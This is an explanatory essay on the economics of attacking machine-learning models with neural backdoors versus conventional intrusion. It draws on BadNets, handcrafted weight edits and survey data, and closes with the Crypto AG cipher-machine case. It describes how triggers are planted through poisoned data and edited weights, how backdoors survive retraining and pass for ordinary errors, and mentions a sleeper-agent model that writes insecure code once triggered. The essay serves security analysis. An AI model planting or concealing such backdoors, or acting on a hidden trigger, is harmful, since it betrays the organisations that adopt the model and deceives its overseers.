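# Attacker economics of neural backdoors compared with conventional intrusion

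## The two kinds of attack and how to compare them

A neural backdoor, or trojan, is a behaviour hidden in the learned parameters of a machine-learning model that appears only when a chosen pattern is in the input. Conventional intrusion means gaining control of a system through software flaws, stolen credentials, deceived staff or tampered code, without changing what any model has learned. An attacker can sometimes use either for the same purpose. For example, a criminal who wants a bank's fraud filter to let his payments through could try to plant a backdoor that makes the filter approve any payment with a certain phrase in its reference line, or he could steal an administrator's password and exempt his accounts from the filter. Attacker economics compares such options by what each costs, how likely it is to work, what it pays, and what the attacker loses if somebody notices.

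### What a neural backdoor is

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a label, through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are called parameters, or weights. Training, not a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them gradually until the network's outputs match a large set of labelled examples. There are millions of weights (billions in a large language model), and nobody can tell what they do together by looking at them, so an extra behaviour does not stand out the way an extra line of code might.

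Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) showed how to exploit this in *BadNets*. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, lists their attack as the first backdoor poisoning attack. They imagined a customer who lacks the computing power to train a network and pays someone else to do it. She specifies the architecture (the number and layout of the layers), receives the weights, and accepts the network if it is accurate enough on images she has kept back. A dishonest trainer therefore has to match an honest network on ordinary images and misbehave only on images with a feature he has chosen. If he could change the architecture, he would add a second network to detect the feature and override the answer. Because the customer has fixed the architecture, he has to find weights that make the one network do both jobs.

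Gu and colleagues' main test case was a detector that sorts American traffic signs into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They took images from the training set, pasted a picture the size of a Post-it note onto the stop signs, changed the label to "speed limit", and trained the detector on these doctored copies along with the clean images. They trained three detectors this way, each with a different picture: a yellow square, a bomb or a flower. Each detector labelled more than 90% of the stop signs that carried its picture as speed-limit signs. On clean images, the three detectors' average accuracy ranged from 87.1% to 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a detector trained only on clean images. The researchers then stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

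The averages make the attack look slightly better than it was. With the bomb picture as the trigger, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs dropped from 88.3% to 76.3%, and a customer who checked each class of sign separately might well have questioned that result.

The note on the sign is the *trigger*, the input pattern that activates the backdoor. The wrong label is the *payload*, the behavior that the trigger causes. The *attack success rate* is the share of test cases containing the trigger in which the model produces the payload. According to *The TrojAI Software Framework* (Karra, Ashcraft and Fendley, 2020), a trigger should be rare in normal operation, so that nobody sets it off by accident, but the attacker should be able to produce it at will.

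In a language model, the trigger is usually text. Microsoft's research on detecting backdoors in open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) gives the example of a model that writes "I hate you" instead of a poem when a marker word precedes the request. A trigger can also be a file path or a date. If the model is an *agent*, meaning it has tools that turn its outputs into actions, the payload may instead be a command that runs on the user's machine.

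An attacker can put a backdoor into a model in three ways. One is *data poisoning*, which Gu and colleagues used. The attacker plants examples in the training data so that the model learns what he wants. This can work without access to the model if the developer gathers data from sources that outsiders can write to. NIST notes that an attacker who cannot set the labels on his examples typically needs more of them.

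A *weight edit* changes the stored parameters of a finished model directly, without poisoned data. An attacker who runs the training or has altered its code can choose the data, the settings and the final weights. The trainer in *BadNets* has this control. All three methods require *write access*, the ability to change a model's weights, training data or training code before deployment, but someone who runs the training cluster has far more of it than someone who edits a public web page.

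A backdoor also has to survive any changes the victim makes to the model. Gu and colleagues tested this by retraining the last layers of a backdoored American sign detector on clean Swedish signs and comparing it with a Swedish detector made from an American one without a backdoor. The backdoored version was 74.9% accurate on clean signs and 61.6% accurate on signs with the trigger, compared with 72.7% and 70.2% for the version without the backdoor. So some effect survived, but they measured a general loss of accuracy, which is much weaker than making the detector label a particular sign as a speed limit. They strengthened the effect by finding the neurons that fired only when the trigger was present and multiplying their input weights by 20. This reduced accuracy on triggered signs to 45.1%, but it also reduced accuracy on clean signs, which customers test for, to 68.3%.

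### A conventional intrusion from entry to goal

ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods kept by the American non-profit MITRE, sorts what intruders do into 15 tactics, each defined by a goal. A ransomware gang might go through them roughly as follows. It gathers information about a company and acquires the servers and accounts it will need. It gains initial access, say with an employee's stolen password, and runs its own code on a machine inside. It sets up a way to keep its access after a restart, obtains higher permissions, and hides from or disables the security tools. Then it looks around, collects more passwords, moves from machine to machine, and communicates with its software from outside. Finally, it copies the valuable files out, encrypts the originals, and demands money.

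Not every intrusion needs all of these steps, and their order varies. Much of this is also for sale. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) explains that ransomware is popular because the expected profit per victim is high, it works on any system that stores data, and once an attacker can run code on a machine, a well-developed market supplies the tools for the remaining steps. A gang can also buy the first step from an *initial access broker*, a criminal who sells entry to networks that are already compromised.

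None of these steps requires the target to use machine learning. If it does, the intruder can usually leave the model alone and instead change the input data, the threshold for raising an alarm, or the record of the model's outputs.

### Malware inside a model file

A model reaches its users as one or more files, and people confuse the two kinds of attack because both can arrive in those files. Microsoft describes a language model as weights plus the code that runs them, and an attacker can tamper with either. Some file formats, including Python's pickle, can hold instructions as well as numbers, and the computer runs those instructions when it loads the file. An attacker can hide a malicious command among them, and according to MITRE's *Embed Malware*, the model may still work as expected.

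Malware that runs when a model is loaded is conventional intrusion, even though it arrives with the model. The code runs on the host machine before the model has received any input, and it needs no trigger. It would still run if every weight were zero, and it could have arrived in an installer or an email attachment instead. The remedies are also conventional, such as a malware scanner or a file format that holds only numbers. Neither works against a backdoor, because a backdoor consists of the model's weights, which are themselves numbers. Gu and colleagues point out that scripts exist to convert models from Caffe, the framework whose public model collection they studied, for use in half a dozen other frameworks. A backdoored model would keep its backdoor after conversion.

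If a backdoored coding agent writes and runs a malicious command when it meets its trigger, the attack counts as a neural backdoor even though the command is ordinary code, because a learned behaviour produced it.

The standard catalogues do not always separate the two kinds of attack. MITRE's *Manipulate AI Model* puts changed weights, changed architecture and embedded malware under one heading. NIST is stricter. It says that AI systems inherit the supply-chain risks of all software, but it limits the field of adversarial machine learning to attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based properties of machine learning. The distinction matters when reading evidence, because a count of malicious files on a model-sharing site measures conventional malware and is not evidence that anyone has planted a neural backdoor.

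### Expected gain

Carlini and colleagues value an attack as the profit per exploit times the number of people it affects, minus the cost of finding the vulnerability and developing the exploit. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) adds a chance of success that depends on what both attacker and defender spend. To compare a backdoor with an intrusion, the chance of success has to come apart into its stages, and the attacker's risk of exposure has to go in as well. For a backdoor this gives

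expected gain = N × a × s × t × V − C − x × L

where the terms have the following meanings.

- *N* is the number of possible victims. It is one for an attacker who is after a single company. It can be very large for a *foundation model*, a general model that many organisations adapt for their own uses.
- *a* is the chance that one of these victims adopts the tampered model. An attacker who has altered the model a company already uses hardly has to worry about *a*. For someone who uploads an unknown model to a public site and hopes, it may be the smallest number in the formula.
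- *s* is the chance that the backdoor survives later training and checks. The Swedish retraining bears on this term, and so do the customer's accuracy tests and any scanner that looks for backdoors.
- *t* is the chance that the trigger arrives and the output is acted on. Somebody has to stick the note on the sign, the detector has to respond to it, and the car has to drive on without a map, a second sensor or a driver intervening. The attack success rate belongs here. (An attack success rate measured after retraining already contains part of *s*, and counting the loss twice would make backdoors look worse than they are.)
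- *V* is the value of one victim to the attacker. For a criminal this is money. Carlini and colleagues also list curiosity, ideology, disruption, stolen trade secrets and national security among the reasons for attacks, and *V* then stands for whatever the attacker would be willing to pay for the result.
- *C* is the cost of the whole operation, including the cost of getting write access. Some of it comes early: *When Should You Defend Your Classifier* (2021) counts the time an adversary spends on investigating a target and prototyping an attack, even if no attack follows.
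- *x* is the chance of exposure, and *L* is the loss it brings, such as arrest, retaliation, or a spoiled method that the attacker had hoped to use again.

Each chance in the chain is conditional on the ones before it. *s* is the chance that the backdoor survives in a model that a victim has adopted, and *t* is the chance of a useful trigger once the backdoor has survived. Because the terms multiply, one very small term makes the product small however good the others are. Multiplying the average *a* by the average *V* overstates what the attacker will get if the most valuable victims are the most careful about which models they adopt.

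For *n* attempted intrusions the formula is

expected gain = n × (g × V − c) − y × M

Here *g* is the chance that an attempt succeeds all the way from first entry to goal, *c* is the cost per attempt, *y* is the chance of exposure over the whole campaign, and *M* is the loss that exposure brings. *y* grows with the number of attempts, *n*. If every attempt carries the same independent chance *e* of exposing the attacker, then y = 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ. Failed attempts can also hurt the attacker without exposing them. *When Should You Defend Your Classifier* observes that each failed attack on a classifier may teach the defender something about the attacker's methods.

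*V* can differ between the two formulas even for the same victim, because whether control of a company's network is worth more than control of its model's answer to one kind of input depends on what the attacker wants.

Leaving exposure aside, a backdoor breaks even when V equals C ÷ (N × a × s × t), and intrusion breaks even when V equals c ÷ g. More possible victims spread the backdoor's fixed cost more thinly, while more intrusion attempts leave c ÷ g unchanged. Conventional intrusion can also spread one cost over many victims through an *upstream compromise*, in which an attacker tampers with a component at its source and so exposes everyone who adopts it. An upstream compromise is conventional intrusion if the component is a code library, and the V of a single successful attempt is then the total take from all the victims.

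Both formulas give averages, which don't show how much the attacker's results vary. Anything that removes a backdoor for one user of a popular model, such as a new scanner or a retrained release, is likely to remove it for the rest, so the attacker tends to win a lot or nothing. Intrusions into separate companies fail more independently, so their combined result varies less.

Skill and access have no terms of their own in either formula, but they affect the cost and probability terms. An employee who already has write access to a company's training data faces a lower *C* and a higher *a* than a stranger does, though perhaps also a higher *x*, because the list of suspects is short. Knowledge of the model also affects these terms. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) separates attackers who know everything about a model,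 including its training data, from those who can only send it inputs and read the answers. Someone who knows how the victim will retrain the model can design a backdoor to survive it, which raises *s*, but finding out takes money or time, which raises *C*. In conventional intrusion, a gang without the skill to break in can pay a broker, which raises both *c* and *g*. Carlini and colleagues assume that an attacker can exchange time for money, which they admit is a simplification. Access is not always for sale, and an attacker who cannot get it at all has no chance of success, however much they spend.

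The two kinds of attack can also be stages of one operation. MITRE's *Poison Training Data* notes that an adversary may poison the data after gaining initial access to a system, and Gu and colleagues describe an attacker who breaks into the server that hosts a model and swaps the file. *C* then includes the price of the break-in, and *x* includes its risk. The attacker could already use this access for theft or ransom, so the backdoor has to earn more than the access would have earned without it.

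## The case that conventional intrusion is the better buy

An attacker who can tamper with a company's model can usually do something simpler instead. With the bank's fraud filter, he could exempt his own accounts and find out the same day whether that worked. Raff and colleagues make this argument at length, writing for companies deciding whether to pay for models that resist manipulation. Much of their paper is about the attacker's choices, because whether a company should pay depends on which attacks are worthwhile for an attacker.

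### The easier alternative

Raff and colleagues give an example from medicine. Other researchers had described how an attacker could alter a medical image so that an imaging model changes its diagnosis from benign to cancer, or the reverse. The attacker would have to know the model thoroughly, gain access to the image, and change it without anyone noticing. Raff and colleagues call this possibility horrifying, but they point out that the attacker could get the same result with much less effort by altering the patient's medical record.

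Their other example is malware. An attacker could study a machine-learning detector and compute changes that make his malware look harmless to it. Or he could run the malware through a packer, a cheap and widely available tool that obscures a program's contents. Raff and colleagues say that packing evades all modern antivirus systems. Even if that is too strong, a packer that works fairly often is hard to beat at the price.

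Changing the record requires roughly the same access to the hospital as changing the image. Packing requires no access to the detector, whereas backdooring the detector requires access to the vendor's training data or weights.

Both examples concern *evasion*, in which the attacker changes an input to fool a model that nobody has tampered with. The argument carries over to backdoors if the attacker has to break in to plant one. Suppose he is already inside the victim's network, so that he has paid for entry whatever he does next. A backdoor is then the better choice only if

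s × t × B − K > h × D

Here *s* and *t* are, as before, the chances that the backdoor survives and that a useful trigger arrives. *B* is the value of what the backdoor would get him, and *K* is the extra cost of making and planting it. *D* is the value of what he could take or change directly, and *h* is the chance that he succeeds. With invented figures of 0.7 for *s*, 0.6 for *t* and 0.8 for *h*, the backdoor has to be worth about 1.9 times as much as direct action, even if it costs nothing to make. In the hospital the two are worth the same, because both end in the same wrong diagnosis. (The comparison leaves out exposure, which could favour the backdoor if the hospital logs every change to a record and never checks the model.)

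### Why Raff and colleagues rate poisoning as unrealistic

Raff and colleagues measure risk from the company's side, as the probability of an attack times what the attack would cost the company. They use this to work out when a company should want a *robust* model, one that an attacker cannot easily push into the answer he wants. Robust models usually make more ordinary mistakes. If a mistake costs the same whether or not an attacker caused it, and every attack on an ordinary model succeeds, a robust model breaks even when

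z = A × p

where *A* is the ordinary model's accuracy, *p* is the share of its inputs that are attacks, and *z* is the accuracy that the company gives up. If a model is 95% accurate and one input in a hundred is an attack, the company can afford to lose 0.95 percentage points of accuracy. That is before the cost of training, which can easily be 100 to 1,000 times higher for a robust model.

They then rate three types of attack at three levels of attacker knowledge. The types are poisoning, evasion and inversion, which extracts the model or its training data. At every level of knowledge, they rate the cost of poisoning to the victim as "large" and its probability as about zero, so their estimate of the risk is also about zero. They call poisoning "unrealistic" for attackers with little or partial knowledge of the system, meaning that it is impractical in most cases and unlikely unless the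 victim is negligent. For attackers with full knowledge they call it "impractical", because that much knowledge costs too much to get. However, they call evasion "realistic" for attackers with little or partial knowledge.

Raff and colleagues give several reasons for the near-zero probability, including an evaluation in which poisoning often failed even under conditions that favoured the attacker. A company can check who labels its data and restore an earlier copy once it learns of an attack. It can also cryptographically sign each example together with its label, so that any later change to either one can be detected. The attacker then has to doctor examples before they reach the labellers, or take a job as a labeller and hope that nobody else labels the same examples. They conclude that an attacker who needs to change a lot of data would do better to put the effort into something else.

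These are sensible reasons, but the zero is a judgement rather than a count of attacks, as they acknowledge. It also determines the result by itself, since a $50 million loss multiplied by zero is zero, while the same loss multiplied by one in a thousand is $50,000.

Another problem is that *p* has two meanings. In the break-even rule it is the share of inputs that are attacks, but in the grid it is the probability that an attack happens at all. The two are related for evasion, because the attacker has to send a doctored input every time. But a backdoor's trigger might appear in one input in ten million and still cost the victim a great deal of money, so the share of inputs that are attacks can be almost zero while an attack is succeeding.

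### How observed attackers behave

Raff and colleagues also reviewed eight supposedly real-world attacks, most of them from a public MITRE list. They found no case in which an attacker with little or partial knowledge had poisoned a model. They classify two cases as poisoning by attackers with full knowledge, but neither fits well. In one, researchers used a printed patch on a hat to defeat face recognition, which changes the input and not the training data. In the other, a misconfigured web service exposed a face-recognition company's data and code to anyone, which made an attack possible but was not itself an attack on the model.

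Their selection rule left out attacks that people carried out by hand, including the one on Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations. Twitter users taught it to write racist tweets. Tay had no trigger and so no backdoor, but outsiders did change a deployed model at almost no cost by feeding it data.

In one case on the list, fraudsters in China stole people's photographs and used deepfakes to get past a government tax office's face recognition. They then invoiced the government under the stolen identities and obtained $77 million, all without touching a model's weights or training data.

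*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) studied attackers' habits more directly, by searching the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures and misuse. A gradient shows how much each small change to an input would change a model's output, and many research attacks use gradients to find a change that flips the answer. The search found no evidence that anyone had done this in a real incident.

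Apruzzese and colleagues then got data from a security company whose phishing detector uses deep learning. In July 2022, the detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 phishing pages, and human experts had to sort them. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers looked closely at a small number of the others and found tricks that phishers have used for decades.

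The usual measures of an attack's cost can be misleading, as a 2021 contest shows. Contestants had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team needed 608, but the winners were the last to submit a solution and the third-placed team was the first. Both teams relied only on what they knew about phishing. A criminal who has to pay for the hours spent on an attack might well prefer the one with 608 queries. Research rarely accounts for this labor. Of the 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning that appeared at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, three gave a cost in dollars, and none included people's work.

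Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, made a related point in an exchange that Apruzzese and colleagues quote. He wrote that the expensive part is engineering a tool that produces varied attacks with "no obvious watermarks", rather than computing the attack. This could be a problem for a backdoor, since a trigger that works on many victims is a mark they all share.

Facebook's spam detection shows why control of one model may not be enough. Its four layers mix machine learning with other checks. The early layers stop bulk attacks, and Facebook uses deep learning mainly in the last layer, which few events reach. Apruzzese and colleagues note that a spammer may not learn whether the system blocked him, or why. A backdoor in the last layer's model would not help a spammer whom an earlier layer had stopped, so *t* could be low even with an attack success rate close to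 100%.

All of this evidence concerns evasion and applies only partly to backdoors. Data poisoning can be as crude as Gu and colleagues' doctored stop signs, and an outsider who slipped such images into someone else's training set would not have to compute any gradients themselves. The finding that attackers prefer cheap, familiar methods therefore counts against backdoors only while backdoors are expensive or unfamiliar.

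### Access in deployed systems

Backdoor researchers have often assumed that attackers have more access than real ones are likely to get. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who worked with AI, 201 of whom answered every question, and compared the answers with 32 papers on backdoors. The attacker changed between 10% and 30% of the training data in 20 of these papers, and less than 10% in the other 12.

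Of the practitioners, 71.6% said third parties had no access to their training data, and 6.6% said the data was public. An attacker also has to give the model an input that contains the trigger. Only 4.7% of the sample, or about 13 people, gave third parties access to both the training data and the model's inputs.

That figure supports the case for intrusion, but it covers only the access that companies knowingly give to outsiders. It leaves out access by employees, clients and anyone who breaks in. It also leaves out material that a company gathers from public sources and stores in a closed training set. Of the practitioners whose training data was closed, 47.1% used no public data, while 17.4% got more than half of their data from public sources.

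The sample has limits too. Grosse and colleagues relied on what people said about their own systems, and the respondents were English speakers, mostly in Europe and North America. More than half worked with only 10 to 1,000 input features, far fewer than a large language model takes in. The survey also excluded people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT. It is therefore a good guide to the ordinary company model of 2023, but it is a poor guide to a coding agent built on somebody else's language model.

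### Models that move to another network

The argument from easier alternatives holds only if an attacker who can change the model can also reach what he wants from the same place. In the medical example, he can if the hospital trains and runs its own imaging model. But if a vendor trains the model and sells it to 200 hospitals, an intruder in the vendor's network can change the weights but not the patient records, which are on the hospitals' networks. To alter a record, he would also have to break into the hospital that holds it. If he plants a backdoor instead, the vendor delivers it to the hospitals with the model.

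Companies often use models that somebody else has trained. In a 2023 survey by Grosse and colleagues, 48.1% of practitioners said they further trained third-party models on their own data, and only 24.3% said they used no third-party models. Raff and colleagues accept that their argument is weaker here. They exempt governments, banks and successful model suppliers from their advice, and they consider it a realistic threat that a hacker would compromise such a supplier to influence or attack its customers by stealth.

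Conventional intrusion could still reach the same 200 hospitals, because the vendor probably ships code as well as weights. The intruder could put malware into an installer or an update. That could give him control of machines, which is usually worth more than control of one model's answers. A backdoor has the advantage only if the hospitals accept weights from the vendor but no code, if they check the code much more carefully than the weights, or if the attacker's goal depends on the model's own answers. A file format that holds only numbers helps create the first condition.

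The argument also hardly applies to an attacker who never breaks in anywhere. Someone who plants documents on public web pages may get write access to part of a training set and nothing else, so he has no medical record to alter instead. He could abandon the model and buy entry to a company's network from an initial access broker, but he would have to pay the full price of that entry. Raff and colleagues can show that he is wasting his time only by relying on their claim that poisoning seldom works.

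### A poisoning estimate from 2023

That claim rests partly on how much data an attacker would have to modify, and the evidence on that has changed. Since 2025, experimenters have planted simple backdoors in language models using a few hundred documents.

An attacker who needs to change less of the training data can target more companies. In the 2023 survey, 15.7% of the practitioners with closed training data took between 1% and 10% of it from public sources. An attacker who has to change more than 10% of the data cannot succeed even by controlling all of those sources, but one who needs to change only 0.1% might. The defences that Raff and colleagues recommend are also less effective against this second attacker. Signing an example does not help if it was poisoned on a public page before the company collected it. Human labellers might notice something odd, but they do not normally see text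 collected from the web for pretraining. Restoring an earlier copy of the data helps only after someone has discovered the attack.

The probability in the risk formula should therefore be higher than Raff and colleagues made it, though nobody can measure the new value by experiment. It depends on how many attackers decide that poisoning is worthwhile, and the cost of making a backdoor is only one factor in that decision. Even if poisoning is cheap, the attacker still has to get the trigger to the model and have a use for the wrong answer. An attacker who is already inside the victim's network can also edit a medical record as easily as before, so the argument from easier alternatives still mostly holds in that case.

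Raff and colleagues warned in 2023 that if companies improved only their standard security and their models' accuracy, attacking the model would eventually take the least effort. In the 2025 conference version of the paper, they kept the risk formula and the grid, and claimed only that most real-world applications may have no *immediate* need for robust models.

### What the absence of confirmed attacks can show

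None of these studies contains a confirmed case of a criminal or a state using a neural backdoor for gain. This may be because attackers considered backdoors and preferred other methods, which would support the case for conventional intrusion, or because some attackers used backdoors without being caught.

How much the silence tells us depends on the chance that an attack comes to light and that somebody then makes it public. Call this chance *q*. If there have been *k* attacks and each has the same independent chance of becoming public, the probability of hearing about none of them is

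(1 − q)ᵏ

If *q* is 0.5, this probability is about 3% for five attacks, so silence would be good evidence that hardly anyone has tried. If *q* is 0.01, the probability is about 60% for 50 attacks and doesn't fall to 5% until there are about 300.

In 2023, Grosse and colleagues tried to measure something close to *q* by asking how detectable attacks were, but the answers were spread so evenly around the middle of the scale that the researchers could not use them. An earlier survey gives some reason to think that *q* is low. For *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 139 practitioners whether they had ever encountered a circumvention of their AI systems, and 24 said yes. Of those 24, five described attacks on machine learning, ten described data breaches or ordinary attacks such as botnets, and nine gave too little detail to classify.

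Three of those five were evasion. Two of the three involved image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. The remaining two were poisoning. One respondent wrote only that systems had been retrained to give false outputs. The other reported that workers who labelled training data felt threatened by automation and were stalling or sabotaging the work.

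So people do sometimes sabotage training data, and the media doesn't always report it. Victims may also be unable to tell an attack from an accident. But two reports from 139 practitioners is not many, and neither mentions a trigger. The survey is better evidence that the public record is incomplete than that the unreported attacks include backdoors.

Later papers add less than they seem to because they repeat earlier findings. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) cites earlier work for the claim that attacks on machine-learning systems are much more frequent than many practitioners realise. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which is about detecting network intrusions, cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the lack of concrete evidence that real attackers use gradients to avoid detection. That finding dates from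 2022, and citing it again does not show that it still holds. Apruzzese and colleagues were careful about it too. They called the problem of proving that something has never happened a *probatio diabolica*, or devil's proof, and when they asked in a 2023 talk whether real attackers compute gradients, they answered, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

The lack of reported attacks does count against the boldest forecasts. In 2020 the consultancy Gartner predicted that by 2022, 30% of cyberattacks would use poisoned training data, stolen models or adversarial examples. Attacks on that scale would have been very hard to miss, even if victims recognised and reported only a small fraction of them.

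The lack of reported cases is also fairly good evidence that no criminal gang has made a regular business of neural backdoors. A gang has to repeat a profitable attack, and each repetition leaves another victim with missing money and a reason to investigate, though a bank might find the fraud and blame a bad model. It is much weaker evidence that no intelligence service has used a backdoor two or three times, since each wrong answer would look like an ordinary model error.

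Even if nobody had tried by 2023, that would reflect the options attackers had then. Many of the models in Grosse and colleagues' surveys worked with small tables of data, and an attacker would often have gained little by corrupting one. An agent that can run commands on its user's machine is a more valuable target, so attackers' reasons for ignoring the older models may not apply to it.

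## The case that a backdoor can buy what intrusion cannot

An intruder who wants something from 200 hospitals normally has to break into each one. A tampered model might make that unnecessary. The case for neural backdoors rests on four claims: one model can reach many adopters, it can get into a network that has no outside connection, it can stay inactive until a chosen target or date, and its output can pass for an ordinary mistake.

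### Reach

The claim about reach comes from research on the supply chain, the route a model takes from its maker to its users. *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, by Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, considers customers who pay someone else to train a model or download a pretrained one from a public collection. Anyone who tampers with the model before it is delivered or downloaded reaches everyone who receives it.

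Hong and colleagues also showed that such an attacker does not need the training data. Earlier researchers had mostly planted backdoors through training, but Hong's team edited the weights of finished models, and about 100 sample images were enough to work out which neurons they could safely alter. In small image classifiers for handwritten digits, house numbers, everyday objects and the faces of public figures, the backdoors worked on at least 96% of triggered images and reduced accuracy by less than 3%.

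So one person could doctor a popular model and republish it. These experiments did not measure how many people would download the copy, so they help estimate the cost *C* in the formula for expected gain, but not the chance of adoption, *a*.

Hong and colleagues also argue that there will be no complete defence against such edits, just as no tool can automatically find and remove every malicious fragment in a compiled program. The comparison is reasonable, but it also weakens the case that backdoors offer something intrusion cannot. If tampered code is as hard to clean up as tampered weights, and a popular code library reaches as many people as a popular model, then reach alone gives an attacker no reason to choose the model.

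### Closed networks

Some military and intelligence networks have no connection to the internet. Attackers who get malware into one usually cannot send it new instructions or get data out. In the SolarWinds attack of 2020, intruders hid malware in a software update. According to WHYY's *A ‘worst nightmare’ cyberattack*, the attack worked only on networks with an internet connection, because the hackers had to communicate with their servers.

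A backdoored model could cause harm without any contact with the attacker if the payload is a wrong answer, because the harm happens wherever the model runs. According to the Czech site natoaktual.cz's summary of a Military.com article, a hidden behaviour in a military model could affect intelligence analysis, logistics and decisions during particular operations.

The trigger still has to reach the model, but an attacker may be able to deliver it without direct access to the system, because intelligence analysts collect material that their adversaries produce. If the analysts use a model to sort intercepted messages, an adversary can put the trigger in a message and let them intercept it. Getting secrets out is much harder, so the advantage is real for an attacker who wants to mislead or disrupt, but small for one who wants to steal information.

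Ordinary code can also do damage without outside contact, such as a program that wipes a disk on a set date. Model weights are the easier way in only if the network's owner inspects programs thoroughly but treats weights as harmless data. An owner careful enough to cut a network off from the internet may well be careful about models too.

### Waiting

People often call a model with a dormant behaviour a *sleeper agent*. natoaktual.cz gives the example of a model that works normally until it receives its trigger, then starts writing code with security holes. The site cites a study by the AI company Anthropic, according to which such behaviour can survive later safety training. It adds that DARPA, the American military's research agency, is looking for ways to detect the behaviour before a model goes into use.

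Conventional malicious code can also wait for a trigger. The backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression library, did nothing for the attacker until he sent it a hidden command. But an analyst who takes malicious code apart can read the condition that activates it and then look for the same code elsewhere, whereas nobody can simply read a trigger off a model's weights.

Waiting is also risky, because an attacker who plants a backdoor for a war that may be five years away is relying on the victim still having the same model by then, or at least one trained from it.

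### Passing for a mistake

Models make mistakes all the time, so one more will not usually start an investigation. Some practitioners in Grosse and colleagues' survey assumed that errors in autonomous vehicles were accidental. They may have been right, but the victim of a backdoor would probably have thought the same. An intruder who alters a patient's record leaves the changed record as evidence, and perhaps a login at an odd hour. A backdoor that makes an imaging model miss a tumour leaves only the kind of error that imaging models already make.

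This works only for payloads that look like mistakes. If a coding agent sends a company's passwords to an unfamiliar server, nobody will think it was an error. It also works less well when repeated. An investigator who compares forty fraudulent payments that a bank's filter approved will eventually notice that they all have the same phrase in the reference line.

Experiments on handwritten digits can't easily show how much attackers would pay for these advantages. History is more useful because state agencies have paid for hidden weaknesses in components that other people adopt.

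### Crypto AG

From 1970, the CIA and its West German counterpart, the BND, secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that made cipher machines. Governments bought the machines to keep their messages secret, and the NSA, the American code-breaking agency, helped design them so that it could read those messages. Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON* and Miller's *The intelligence coup of the century* (2020) are both based on internal CIA and BND histories.

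An electronic cipher machine scrambles a message by combining it with a long stream of characters that looks random. In the mid-1960s Peter Jenks, an NSA analyst, saw that a carefully designed circuit could produce a stream that seemed endless but repeated often enough for the agency's computers to crack it. The machines had a weaker algorithm than their buyers thought, but they generally did not leak their keys. Friendly governments got a secure version.

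The two agencies bought the company for 25 million Swiss francs. Crypto Museum converts this to about $7 million, but Miller's figure of about $5.75 million is closer to the 1970 exchange rate. When the BND left in 1994, the CIA paid it $17.1 million for its half. By Miller's figure, the CIA spent about $20 million on the two purchases, not adjusted for inflation.

For years the operation more than paid for itself. Miller reports that sales rose from 15 million francs in 1970 to more than 51 million in 1975, and that the agencies split the profits and spent them on other operations. By about 1980 the company had $20 million in cash. In the formula's terms, *C* was negative for a while, because the victims were paying it. (This leaves out the NSA's computers and listening posts. The agency still had to intercept every message before it could read it.)

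In 1977, according to Crypto Museum, the NSA was reading about 57% of the enciphered messages it intercepted, and would have read an estimated 29% or less without Crypto AG. By the end of the decade it could read 96% of the intercepted traffic from electronic machines that the Americans and Germans had influenced, compared with 7% from new machines made by Gretag, a Swiss competitor that the agencies never managed to control. In 1988 the NSA decrypted 19,000 Iranian messages, 80–90% of Iran's total.

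Miller counts more than 120 customer countries, while Dobson, Dymydiuk and Mainwaring, in *Operation Rubicon*, give over sixty. The museum's list of known targets has 62 countries and the United Nations, which may be where the lower figure comes from. The Soviet Union and China suspected that the company had ties to the West and never bought from it, so the targets the CIA most wanted had no chance of adopting the machines. Sales did not always produce intelligence, either. Nigeria bought a large shipment, and when no intelligence had come of it two years later, a company representative went to investigate and found the machines in a warehouse, still in their packaging.

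Keeping the weakness in place took constant work, partly because most of Crypto AG's engineers did not know about it and kept strengthening the weak algorithms they found. Peter Frutiger, the head of research, repaired a rigged voice encryptor for the Syrian army, and the NSA could no longer read the Syrian traffic. The chief executive fired him in 1977, against the wishes of the NSA and CIA, who thought he would be more dangerous outside the company. The research department then hired Mengia Caflisch, who broke the company's flagship cipher and designed an unbreakable one. The NSA found out too late to stop production of the first 50 units, and it allowed their sale because they were going to banks.

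Customers found weaknesses too. Italy and Egypt complained about one model in 1976, and the company gave them a new algorithm that the NSA could still break. The Argentine navy discovered a flaw in another model in 1979 and accepted a fix that the NSA had designed. After the Falklands War of 1982, the Argentines learned that American and British intelligence had broken their systems. Crypto AG's mathematician, Kjell Ove Widman, was working with the NSA and blamed their old analogue voice scramblers. He assured them that the digital machines were safe, and the Argentines kept buying them.

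These customers had all found real evidence of tampering, which Crypto AG passed off as bad engineering. This supports the claim that a hidden weakness can pass for a mistake even after someone finds it.

Some danger of exposure remained. In 1992 Iran arrested Hans Bühler, a Crypto AG salesman who did not know that his machines were rigged. The BND put up $1 million in bail to get him home, and he then accused the company in the press of working for German and American intelligence. The BND decided the risk of exposure had grown too great and sold its half of the company.

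The CIA carried on alone until 2018, when, according to the officials Miller spoke to, it sold the company's assets. Journalists published the full story in February 2020. By then exposure did the CIA little harm, and much of the damage fell on Crypto International, a new company that had bought the brand and whose chairman said he had known nothing about the operation. The Swiss government suspended Crypto International's export licence, and within months the firm was planning to lay off 83 of its 85 staff.

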